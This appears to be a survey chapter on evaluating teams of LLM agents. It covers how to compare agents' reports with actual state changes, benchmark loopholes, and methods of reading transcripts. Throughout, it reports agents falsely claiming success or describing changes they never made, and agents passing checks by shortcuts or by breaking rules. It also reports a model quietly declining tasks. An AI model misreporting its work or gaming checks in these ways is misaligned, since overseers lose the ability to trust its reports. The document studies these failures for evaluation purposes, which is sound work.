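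The failures also differed between environments. In the computing budget environment, many agents in large teams never acted on the jobs. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents can also send too many requests. In one Anthropic experiment, agents that could coordinate only through a shared queue sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

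At the clinic, the agents often had the facts but didn't act on them. In some scenarios, the facts that made a patient's case urgent arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book such a patient in time, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact by its last action 57% of the time. When Sonnet 5's agents missed such a patient, 78% of the time they offered something else, such as a place on a waiting list, self-care advice or a referral to the emergency department, so a transcript of the call could easily read as good service.

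The group orders went wrong partly because of timing. Messages reached an agent only between its turns, so it could place an order before reading a message already sent to it. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it in only 47% to 67% of runs. Agents that had received the request honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, while those that hadn't received it honoured it 19% to 36% of the time. Anyone reading the messages in the order they were sent could therefore think an agent had ignored a request it never saw.

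Agents in these teams also made claims about people that their information didn't support. A Claude judge found at least one such claim in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. Paliskara and colleagues didn't compare the judge's decisions with human ones or show that the claims caused any failures.

### Remedies that matched the failure

In the computing budget task, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, which raised the Claude teams' scores at every size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outscored the coordinator, but the largest teams still scored below it. In the release queue task, the teams' problem was that they rarely merged the most valuable changes first. When the researchers told the agents the release manager's priorities and a lead announced which change to drop, the teams reached 97%. Opus 5 teams did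 about as well with the priorities and no lead, so they needed an agreed order but not a lead to set it.

Clinic teams improved most with plain instructions. The researchers told agents not to pass urgent patients on to an alternative, to act on facts from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both final rates were higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator ran without these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a team would still do better if the coordinator had them too.

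The researchers reran failed group-order episodes. When they changed nothing, the agents honoured the request in 45.5% of the Opus 5 episodes. Letting only a lead place the order barely improved this, to 47.4%, while blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%. Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with 30.3%, 29.4% and 62.3%. Without the plain rerun for comparison, using a lead would have seemed to fix almost half of the failures.

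### Which tasks suit a team

The flaw-hunting task was convenient for a team because its members could work on different code without waiting for each other, and the team could judge each finding separately and add it to a list. The same is partly true of the financial research on which teams did well in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. In CooperBench and the release queue, by contrast, the agents' work had to fit together in one program. In the computing budget and clinic cases, whatever one agent took was unavailable to the others, so each agent's right action depended on what the rest were doing.

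The comparison also depends on whether one agent could have had all the information. The coordinators in *Worse Together* saw every request, and the single agents in CooperBench saw both features. In the game that Shu and colleagues used, the characters had different skills and started in different places, so they needed to talk. Separate agents may be unavoidable when people don't want to share their requests or each already has an assistant. In those cases, a team may be the best option available even if it scores below a coordinator.

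Dividing work among agents helps less when a single agent already does most of it well. The web applications were easy to divide into a database, an interface and other parts, but single agents running on Opus 5.5 already passed about 90% of the tests. *TeamBench* (2026), which tests teams with separate roles, found gains of 12 to 20 points for several models with low solo scores, but only 2.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, and losses for two other models. This pattern resembles Kim and colleagues' 45% rule, but part of it may be due to chance, because a model that happens to do badly alone will tend to show a larger gain on any second measurement.

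More agents usually make coordination harder. On the simulated physical tasks in *CoCoBench* (2026), average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, although the strongest models held fairly steady. Teams with fixed roles or procedures often don't improve results enough to justify even a modest overhead. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent under the same conditions on ten benchmarks, and at most one of the six scored higher.

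Repairing one faulty calculation in the billing program looks like a job for one agent. Checking several thousand old invoices for overcharges would suit a team much better, since one invoice's correctness doesn't depend on the others. If two agents have to change the same program, at least one should be able to run the combined version before the program's owner accepts it.

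## Comparing agents' claims with what actually changed

When agents finish a job, they usually report what they did. The report may describe work that nobody did, or leave out changes that matter. To check the report, the owner has to compare it with a record the agents didn't write.

The owner copies the environment state before the agents start and again when they stop, then lists every difference between the copies. Next, the owner looks for a difference that matches each claim in the agents' report. Finally, the owner looks for differences that no claim mentions.

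### Four claims about five invoices

Suppose agents A and B spend an evening correcting invoices in the billing database, which nobody else uses that evening.

| Invoice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | $100, unpaid | $90, unpaid |
| 102 | $80, unpaid | $80, unpaid |
| 103 | $60, unpaid | $54, unpaid |
| 104 | $45, paid | $45, paid |
| 105 | $70, unpaid | $70, cancelled |

Their report makes four claims:

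1. "We corrected invoice 101 to $90."
2. "We corrected invoice 102 to $60."
3. "We corrected invoice 103 to $45."
4. "We checked invoice 104, and its total was already right."

The table confirms the claim about invoice 101. Invoice 102 still has its old total, so the claim about it is false. Invoice 103 did change, but to $54, so the agents either entered the wrong total or misreported the right one. Invoice 104 is unchanged, which fits the claim about it, but the table would look the same if neither agent had opened the invoice. Checking whether they did requires a log of what the agents read. One of the agents also cancelled invoice 105, but they didn't report it, so an owner who checked only the four claims would miss it.

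The owner can make this comparison without knowing the right answers, because it tests whether the report is true, not whether $90 is the correct total for invoice 101. Testing the work itself requires an outside standard with two parts, for which *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) uses programmers' terms. The *postcondition* requires the requested changes to be present, and the *frame condition* requires everything else to be unchanged.

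Comparing earlier and later copies doesn't show what happened in between. If agent A cancels an invoice and agent B restores it, the copies match, although the customer may have received two emails. The owner should therefore copy the outgoing mail too. The comparison also doesn't show which agent made each change, so a team needs a log that records this.

### How τ²-bench and AppWorld check the final state

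Two benchmarks automate one part of this comparison, checking what actually changed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of customer-service tasks, which *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended. In these tasks, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model and uses tools to read or change the database of a shop or an airline. The designers wrote down the changes a correct agent would make, and applying those changes to a fresh database produces the target state. A run passes only if its final database is identical to the target. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this *final-state evaluation*.

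In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's rules allow the return or the exchange, but not both. The customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can word the conversation in any way.

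Comparing whole databases catches unwanted changes as well as missing ones, since a single extra cancellation makes the databases differ. But it works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial agents on the tasks and rewrote the customers' instructions until they could find no ambiguity.

τ²-bench adds technical support for mobile phones, where the customer has tools too. The agent can enable roaming in the phone company's system, for example, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. Small programs then test the final state for particular conditions, such as whether the phone has service. These programs accept any route to a working phone, but they can miss a harmful change that their authors didn't think to test for.

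AppWorld covers personal errands. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine apps, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo, with 101 database tables and about 100 users. Its tests examine how the database changed. In one task, an agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. According to Abrich, the tests for this task check which tables changed, whether the agent edited or deleted existing requests, and whether each new request matches the amount its recipient owes.

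The tests for that task don't count the new requests, so an agent that bills the same coworker twice still passes. To look for such gaps, Abrich took 16 groups of AppWorld tasks, with three variants each, and repeated the last change in a correct run. The repetition altered the data in five groups, and the tests caught it in three. They missed it in all six tasks of the other two groups. Adding a test that counted the new records caught every duplicate in those tasks and still passed every correct run. The gap may have had little effect on published scores. Of 249 older runs that sent a payment request, 29 sent the same one twice, but all 29 had already failed. Abrich also cites an audit that found the evidence consistent with all 220 recorded successes in a sample of AppWorld runs, although the audit didn't cover changes outside the task.

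### Agents that report success after failing

τ²-bench and AppWorld grade the final state but don't check whether the agent described it truthfully. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, added that step to existing runs from both.

The τ²-bench data consist of 9,876 runs by models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark's checks marked 1,730 of these runs as failures. Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. If the message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no admission of failure, the run counted as a false success. If it contained only phrases such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human, it counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

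| Type of task | Runs | Failures | False successes | Honest failures | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The percentages are shares of failures. In 616 runs, about 6% of the total, the agent said a job was done when it wasn't. The rate was about 10% in the airline and retail tasks. These false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's private reasoning often explained why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

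The phrase search is reasonably reliable at labeling the last message. It agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures (Cohen's kappa 0.86). But it doesn't match each claim to a difference in the database. A run fails if any part of the final state is wrong, so an agent that issued a refund correctly but forgot to change a second booking would count as a false success, even if its last message mentioned only the refund.

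Errors in the benchmark would also inflate the count. Kirgis and colleagues had two models reread failed runs from τ-bench's airline tasks to look for cases where the agent had followed the rules and served the customer but the answer key was wrong. In such cases, the agent's claim of success may be true.

The low telecom rate is interesting because only in those tasks can the simulated customer check the result. If an agent says the phone works, the customer can look at the phone and disagree. The wording of the phrase search can't explain the whole difference, since the telecom rate would be only about 21% even if every ambiguous case were a false success. But the telecom tasks are just one set, with 15 false successes, and they differ from the others in many ways. Advani treats the effect of independent checking as a hypothesis.

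In 75.8% of the AppWorld failures with an explicit claim, the agent claimed success. AppWorld agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, so Advani didn't have to interpret any wording. The rate isn't comparable with the τ²-bench figures, because the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) were all several generations old and Advani used only two of the four agent designs. The other two never recorded "fail", so their "success" carried no information.

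The figure also leaves out 1,042 runs that stopped without a verdict. The other runs of the two designs included 1,425 false successes and 454 honest failures. If all the runs without a verdict failed, false successes made up 49% of failures. But of the 2,014 runs that the two designs recorded as a "success", 71% had failed.

### Why LLM judges missed false successes

A company that runs agents might ask an LLM judge to read transcripts and pick out the false successes. Advani tested five models as judges on about 300 τ²-bench runs, using several sets of instructions. In some, the judge had to work through a checklist or go turn by turn. Another version removed everything the agent had said, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool results.

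The best AUROC was 0.640, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored this when it couldn't see the agent's last message, and 0.576 when it could. It scored 0.632 when given the benchmark's own list of expected actions, so missing information about the task can't be the whole problem.

Advani's explanation is that the judges trusted confident closings. Three of the judges rated runs that ended with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended with admissions of failure. Part of that difference may have been deserved, because some of the runs had really succeeded. But the pattern also appeared among failed runs alone. When Advani paired each false success with each honest failure, the judges rated the false success as more complete in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs, depending on the judge and its instructions.

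The AppWorld result is weaker evidence than it seems. In that test, the judges read only the sequence of tool calls, and the best AUROC was 0.537. Advani concludes that they mistook long, complicated sequences for completed work. But the test compared 100 false successes with 100 honest failures and asked whether each agent had completed its task. The right answer was no in all 200 cases, so a perfect judge would have given them all the same score, which produces an AUROC of 0.5. A fair test would have included runs that succeeded.

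### Simple classifiers and circular labels

Advani also trained classifiers that weigh only the words and pairs of words in a transcript. They separated false from true successes with an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85 when given the last messages from τ²-bench tasks left out of training. A neural language model with 184 million parameters did no better. The classifiers did worse on new subjects, scoring 0.67 to 0.70 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

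Advani calculates that flagging 10% of runs for human review would catch 72% of false successes with a classifier and 13% with the best judge, but these percentages aren't comparable. The accompanying false-alarm figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of them. AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifiers still did clearly better by that measure.

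A more serious worry is circularity. Advani used phrases in the last message to decide which failures were false successes, then trained classifiers on the same messages. Every false success therefore contains a completion phrase, but a true success may not. Suppose 40% of true successes also contained one. A program that only looked for these phrases, with no ability to tell whether a claim was true, would rank every false success above the other 60% of true successes and tie with the matching 40%, for an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 / 2 = 0.8.

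Advani reports three controls:

- Removing the 30 most useful words and word pairs lowered one classifier's AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. But those 30 accounted for just 22% of the classifier's total weighting, so many similar phrases remained.
- Training on everything except the last message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the last message alone. This is better evidence, because the labelling rule never used the earlier text. Still, both scores are close to those from a random split of the runs, in which the same task can appear in training and testing. A classifier could do well there by learning which tasks agents tend to fail.
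- On AppWorld, where the labels don't depend on any wording, a classifier that read only tool calls reached 0.953.

The AppWorld control removes the overlap in wording but tests something different. All 1,879 of its runs had failed, so the classifier was separating agents that had recorded "success" from agents that had recorded "fail", which anyone can read in the database field. An owner needs to know which of the recorded successes are real. A more direct control on τ²-bench would compare false successes only with true successes whose last messages match the same rule.

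The classifiers may still be useful for choosing which transcripts a person should read first, as Advani proposes. Half of the runs they flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. For many claims, an owner who can see the database can do better by checking it directly. Checking whether a promised refund exists, for example, requires no judge or answer key.

### Progress reports during a run

Agents also report on unfinished work, and other software often acts on those reports. A harness may stop an agent that says it has finished, and another agent may start its own work based on that claim. In one run described in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), a customer's connection needed a speed of at least 200 megabits per second but measured 27.5. The model declared the task complete, and the harness stopped.

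Wang and colleagues tested progress reports by adding a rule to τ²-bench that every message to the customer had to end with a tag for the current stage: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. To find the right tag, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and examined the result. This applied the before-and-after check to every message instead of only the last. Before any action, the environment is the same whether the agent is still gathering information or ready to act, so either tag counted as right.

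Of eleven models tested on all the telecom tasks, four usually left out the tag naming their current stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 nearly always included it, and their tags were correct at least 90% of the time before they acted and 87% of the time after they finished. In the middle of a task, they were correct only 6% to 12% of the time. Most of these errors understated progress. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already left, and the rest marked the task as complete too early.

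Newer models had a different weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 74% to 100% of the time during the work but only 48% to 64% of the time once it was complete, and all their errors at that point named an earlier stage. Some of this may be reasonable caution, since a customer hadn't always confirmed that the problem was gone. (GPT-6 Astra also wrapped its replies in extra formatting, which the researchers had to remove before they could score the tags.)

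A second test, with 12 scripted office and customer-support scenarios, produced the result most relevant to teams. When the researchers took away a tool that the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, averaged over nine models, although the task was just as unfinished as before. The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show which mattered, and a model might use "completed" to mean that its own part was over. But agents in a team routinely hand over unfinished steps, and a colleague who reads "completed" may not know whether it refers to the whole task or only to that agent's part.

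Relying on such reports can also lower success rates. In another experiment, agents whose sessions depended on a stage tag had a task completion rate 13 percentage points lower than agents whose sessions ended when they stopped calling tools. Only 1.6% of the sessions that depended on the tag stopped too early because of a false "completed", while 22.7% stopped because the tag was missing. The agents using tags also had longer instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

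### Pull requests that describe missing changes

Each pull request in a real software project contains both a description and the changes themselves, so the two can be compared. This comparison can expose claims like that of the CooperBench agent that reported adding a missing "bypass check". In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents.

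A simple formula scored each request by comparing the length of the description with the amount of changed code, and by checking whether the file types mentioned had really changed and whether the wording suited the kind of task. By this measure, 406 requests (1.7%) were highly inconsistent, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

On 600 requests that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, 74% of those the formula flagged were inconsistent, and it missed 45% of the inconsistent ones. It can detect a description that mentions tests when no test file changed, but not one that names the right file and misstates what the new code does.

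Two of the researchers classified the problems in 432 requests that they had judged at least partly inconsistent. The most common problem, found in 45.4% of them, was a description that claimed changes absent from the code. Another 22.0% understated what had changed, as with the unmentioned cancellation of invoice 105, and 18.8% contained only generic or placeholder text. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty requests and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some agents described a plan they never carried out rather than falsely reporting finished work.

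Projects accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of that gap is due to Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 inconsistent requests and had only eight of its 234 accepted. For the other four agents together, the rates work out to 62% and 82%. The association remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. It doesn't show that the descriptions caused the rejections, because projects would reject a request with no code in it however it was described.

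Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion from the same dataset in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*. They compared 24,014 agent requests with 5,081 human ones and found that the agents' descriptions resembled the code at least as closely as the humans' did. Agents averaged 0.12 and humans 0.10 on a measure of shared vocabulary, and both averaged about 0.93 on a measure that uses a neural network to compare meaning.

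But a description can be similar to the code and still be wrong about it. If a description says the code rejects expired coupons and the code accepts them, both measures may still rate the two as a good match, because they share the words "expired" and "coupon" and concern the same subject. One invented sentence in a long and otherwise accurate description would also barely change the score. The neural measure leaves little room for such faults to lower the score, since even the worst-matched request in the study scored 0.63. Ogenrwot and Businge note that their measures don't capture whether code is correct.

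The two studies are compatible. Ogenrwot and Businge included only requests that projects had accepted, which removes most of the inconsistent ones that Gong and colleagues found. A problem affecting about 2% of requests would also barely change an average. Ogenrwot and Businge's comparison with humans is still useful because people write inaccurate descriptions too, and Gong and colleagues have no such comparison.

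### Right results from doing nothing or breaking rules

An agent that does nothing can pass some checks of the final state, as the airline refund in the first section showed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o passed 35%. A score on such a benchmark means little unless it is compared with a do-nothing agent's score. To keep a do-nothing agent from passing the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues confirmed that each problem stayed unsolved until someone had taken every step of the solution.

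An agent can also reach the right state by improper means. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this when they introduced τ-bench, giving the example of an agent that returns an item without the customer's explicit consent. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often similar violations occur by running three models on τ-bench and having GPT-5 check every transcript. The violations included breaking the company's rules, misstating them, inventing data, claiming actions the agent hadn't taken, and ignoring the customer's wishes or questions.

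| Runs | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, passed | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail, passed without a violation | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline, passed | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline, passed without a violation | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes therefore involved a violation, depending on the model and the type of task. In retail, Mistral ranked ahead of Kimi when only final states counted, but behind it when violations counted too. People reread all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged for violations and confirmed about 94% to 95% of each model's cases. This check supports the violations GPT-5 found but doesn't show how many it missed.

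The headline range does not distinguish serious violations from minor ones, so one inaccurate remark about a refund policy disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does. But a check of claims should catch some of these violations. In GPT-5's successful airline runs, 19% of violations were mismatches between what the agent said it did and what it did. Typically, the agent agreed to take an action and never took it. Advani's count covers only failed runs, so it leaves out all of these cases.

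A few of the passes were accidental. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act, and the unchanged database happened to match the target. Comparing final database states can also be too harsh. Cao and colleagues found tasks in which it rejected a legitimate alternative available to the customer.

The usual check for software is a set of automatic tests, but these leave out much of what a project wants from a change. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this gap in a research note on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. It asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough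 to merge.

That estimate accounts for the reviewers' strictness. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the AI approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower on average under human review than under the automatic tests.

Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem despite passing every test. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, since they had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise a change after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. An owner can expose a false claim about a missing file in seconds, but a bad repair that passes the tests may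 go unnoticed until someone who knows the program reads it.

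## What people and AI judges find when they read transcripts

Comparing the billing database before and after a run can show that the agents never corrected invoice 102, but it can't show why. They may have misread the request, or each may have assumed the other was handling it. To find out, someone has to read the transcript. One reader's impression of one run is weak evidence, so researchers read transcripts of many runs using a *coding scheme*, a fixed list of defined labels, and count how often each label applies.

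### How readers build a coding scheme

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Several people read a sample of transcripts and write down in their own words what went wrong.
2. They group similar notes, then name and define each group.
3. Each person labels new transcripts alone, and the team measures how well the labels agree, often with Cohen's kappa.
4. They discuss disagreements, rewrite unclear definitions and label again, until agreement is high and new transcripts stop suggesting new labels.
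5. They give the definitions to an LLM judge, compare its labels with human ones, and let it label the remaining transcripts.

The best-known scheme for classifying failures in agent teams is MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, 2025). Six expert readers helped build it, and people using it agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.88. An LLM judge agreed with them slightly less well (0.77) and then labelled more than 1,600 runs from seven software frameworks for building agent teams, including ChatDev and MetaGPT.

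The MAST taxonomy lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work. Four of the 14 resemble busywork.

| Kind of failure | What a reader sees | Share of all failures labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | Agents redo a step they have already finished | 15.7% |
| Unaware of when to stop | Agents carry on after the work is done or can't progress | 12.4% |
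| Incorrect verification | Agents check the result but miss what is wrong with it | 9.1% |
| No or incomplete verification | Agents skip the check or do only part of it | 8.2% |

The shares for the 14 kinds of problem add up to 100%, but one run can have several labels, so the shares don't show how many runs had each problem. If the average run had three labels, step repetition would appear in about 47% of runs.

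The shares also depend on how the teams work. MAST's runs come from systems whose agents share a workspace and an orchestrator (an agent or program that directs the others). *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists step repetition among the failures that don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Agents with separate contexts can still repeat themselves in messages, as the CooperBench pairs did.

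Readers find it harder to agree on what caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people read failed runs and named the agent most responsible and the step where the failure began. Before discussion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. After discussion they agreed on every run, but that doesn't prove each failure had a single cause. If agent A misstates a tax rate and agent B copies it without checking, a reader could reasonably blame either. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such cases are common because agents' actions depend on one another, and its benchmark keeps each reader's own explanation.

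### A scheme for failed debates

MAST covers teams that carry out tasks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* presents a scheme for classifying failures in debates, based on 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. A language model summarised each debate and proposed labels, which the researchers and their software sorted into six broad categories.

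Three readers then checked the scheme against 200 of the failed debates. They described what had gone wrong before seeing the scheme, so that its labels would not influence what they found. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the scheme's detailed labels. Once they could see the scheme, their sets of detailed labels overlapped by 73% (shared labels as a share of all labels used).

The most common problem was failing to correct or recover from a mistake, which happened in 94.9% of the failed debates. That figure is high almost by definition, because a debate ends with a wrong answer only if the agents don't correct it. The timing of errors is more informative, as they peaked in the second round, when agents first read one another's answers.

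### The missing successes

Schemes like these come mostly from failed runs. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) reused 1,048 of MAST's runs, 865 of which had failed. Counting how often a pattern appears in failed runs can't show that it causes or even predicts failure, because the pattern may be just as common in successful runs.

Suppose the owner of the billing program has records of 1,000 runs, of which 200 failed. The owner reads the failures and finds repeated status updates in 120 of them, or 60%. Repetition is a warning sign only if it appears in a smaller share of the 800 successes, which the owner hasn't read.

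| Successes with repetition | All runs with repetition | Share of those that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (10%) | 200 | 60% |
| 240 (30%) | 360 | 33% |
| 480 (60%) | 600 | 20% |

In the last row, runs with repeated updates fail 20% of the time, the same rate as all runs. The 200 failed transcripts are identical in all three cases, so the owner can't tell the cases apart by reading those more carefully and has to read some successful transcripts too.

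Huang and colleagues had an LLM judge check 1,828 runs for "implicit failures", local errors that don't decide the outcome on their own. The judge found at least one in 75.2% of the failed runs and 54.3% of the successful ones. Unnecessary actions, the type closest to busywork, made up 16.4% of these errors. In one example, an agent dealt with a cookie notice instead of opening the page it had already found.

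The same labels give some idea of how often agents catch one another's mistakes. According to the judge, the agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it in 35% of cases, a managing agent intervened in 10%, and another ordinary team member repaired the error in only 1.4%.

The debate researchers also examined 500 debates that ended correctly and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table compares these debates with failed ones on similar questions.

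| Error | Correct debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning is just as common in successful debates as in failed ones, so it is a poor explanation of failure. Premature consensus seems to separate the two groups well, but they were labelled differently. The model was told that the failed debates had gone wrong and asked to explain why, while it listed errors in the correct ones without being told the outcome.

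A smaller set of debates suggests that this difference matters. For each of 152 questions, it contains one debate that ended correctly and one that didn't. A model labelled all 304 debates without knowing which had ended correctly, and found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates. This suggests that much of the earlier gap came from knowing the outcome or from comparing questions of unequal difficulty. The even split doesn't fully explain the gap, because the two comparisons used different models and slightly different definitions.

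Looking only at failures can also reverse the apparent effect of a design choice. Consensus errors made up a larger share of failed debates when agents had tools to look up evidence. But the tools cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, and consensus errors became rarer overall.

A list of failures can hide the fact that the debates helped. Across six sets of questions, the majority answer was right in 39% of debates after the first round, and the final answer was right in 56%. The final answers were more accurate on five of the six sets and less accurate on ethics questions. This comparison doesn't account for the extra computation used after the first round. Some agents may also have given no usable answer at first, since the first majority on the medical questions was right only 7% of the time, well below what guessing would achieve.

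### Warnings one round ahead

The researchers used the 304 paired debates to test whether a program could warn of an error. After each round, a classifier predicted whether a particular error would begin in the next round. It used the agents' answers and stated confidence, including how evenly the agents were split and who had just switched, but did not use the text of their messages.

| Error | AUROC | Debates classified correctly | Same, if the program never warns |
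|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.75 | 66% | 56% |
| Disagreement left unresolved | 0.78 | 58% | 55% |
| No recovery after an agent answers "unknown" | 0.96 | 89% | 69% |

The best result is for an error that is easy to predict. A rule that warned whenever an agent abstained caught 92% of those cases. For the other two errors, the gain over never warning was modest. An LLM judge that read the messages did worse on all three, with AUROCs of 0.57, 0.58 and 0.79, although it could answer only yes or no, which tends to lower AUROC.

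The three predicted errors were about as common in debates that reached the right answer as in those that didn't, so an accurate warning of premature consensus is little help in predicting whether the team will get the question wrong.

### What scores hide

Transcripts can also show that a score is misleading. Kirgis and colleagues call the systematic study of agents' records *log analysis* and propose four principles for it. Evaluators should decide in advance which conclusion they are testing and make sure the record is complete enough to test it, including the instructions the agent received. They should check an AI judge's labels against human ones, preferably on transcripts they didn't use to define the labels. They should also compare how often a pattern occurs in successes and in failures before claiming it matters.

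They applied these principles to τ-bench's airline tasks and found that 25 of the 50 were flawed. In some, the answer key broke the airline's rules, and in others the customer's instructions were ambiguous or the database contained an error. The benchmark's reliability score is the share of tasks that an agent passes all five times it tries them. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score for 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that, on average, the models passed less than 2% of the flawed tasks all five times, which fits the view that the tasks were at fault.

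AI judges helped find these flaws but couldn't replace the manual check, in which people judged 25 tasks flawed. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of those 25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. People also disagreed with each other, since an earlier manual audit by another group flagged 24 tasks, only 20 of which were among the 25.

A low score can also hide refusals. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* described a review of 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests. One model had used the answer-submission tool to decline about 30% of its tasks. A program that counts submissions would record such a refusal as a completed attempt with a wrong answer. If such a model solved half of the tasks it tried, it would score 35%, and anyone who saw only the score would underestimate its ability.

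An agent can score well on a task while skipping the work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The agent had to run three programs in order and report the labels of two lines on the resulting chart. Instead, it found the labels written in the third program and reported them correctly, without running the sequence or reproducing any results.

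Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners, LLM judges instructed to look for one kind of flaw, and compared them with human readers. The results varied widely. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the transcripts in which an agent could have passed by guessing and correctly cleared 86% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of the transcripts in which a broken tool had affected the run.

GPT-5.4's scanner for broken tools caught 74% of the real cases and cleared 89% of the other transcripts. But the published figures imply that only about 3% of transcripts had the problem, so roughly five out of six flags were false alarms. A person has to check the flags before anyone acts on them.

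For an owner who can't read everything, 75 randomly chosen transcripts with no sign of a problem are fairly good evidence that it affects fewer than 5% of runs. If the problem were in 5% of transcripts and a human reader noticed it 80% of the time, the reader would have a 4% chance of finding it in each transcript. The chance of finding nothing in 75 would be 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. Mohl and colleagues calculate that it takes about 120 clean transcripts with a scanner that notices only half of the cases.

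### Runs too long to read

Some runs are too long for anyone to read in full. *TRANSECT* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that condenses these runs into timelines. The tool numbers the main agent's outputs in order and extracts facts already in the record, such as token use and the launch of each helper agent. LLM judges then label what the main agent was doing at each point, using categories the evaluator defined. Each label links to the original text so that readers can check it.

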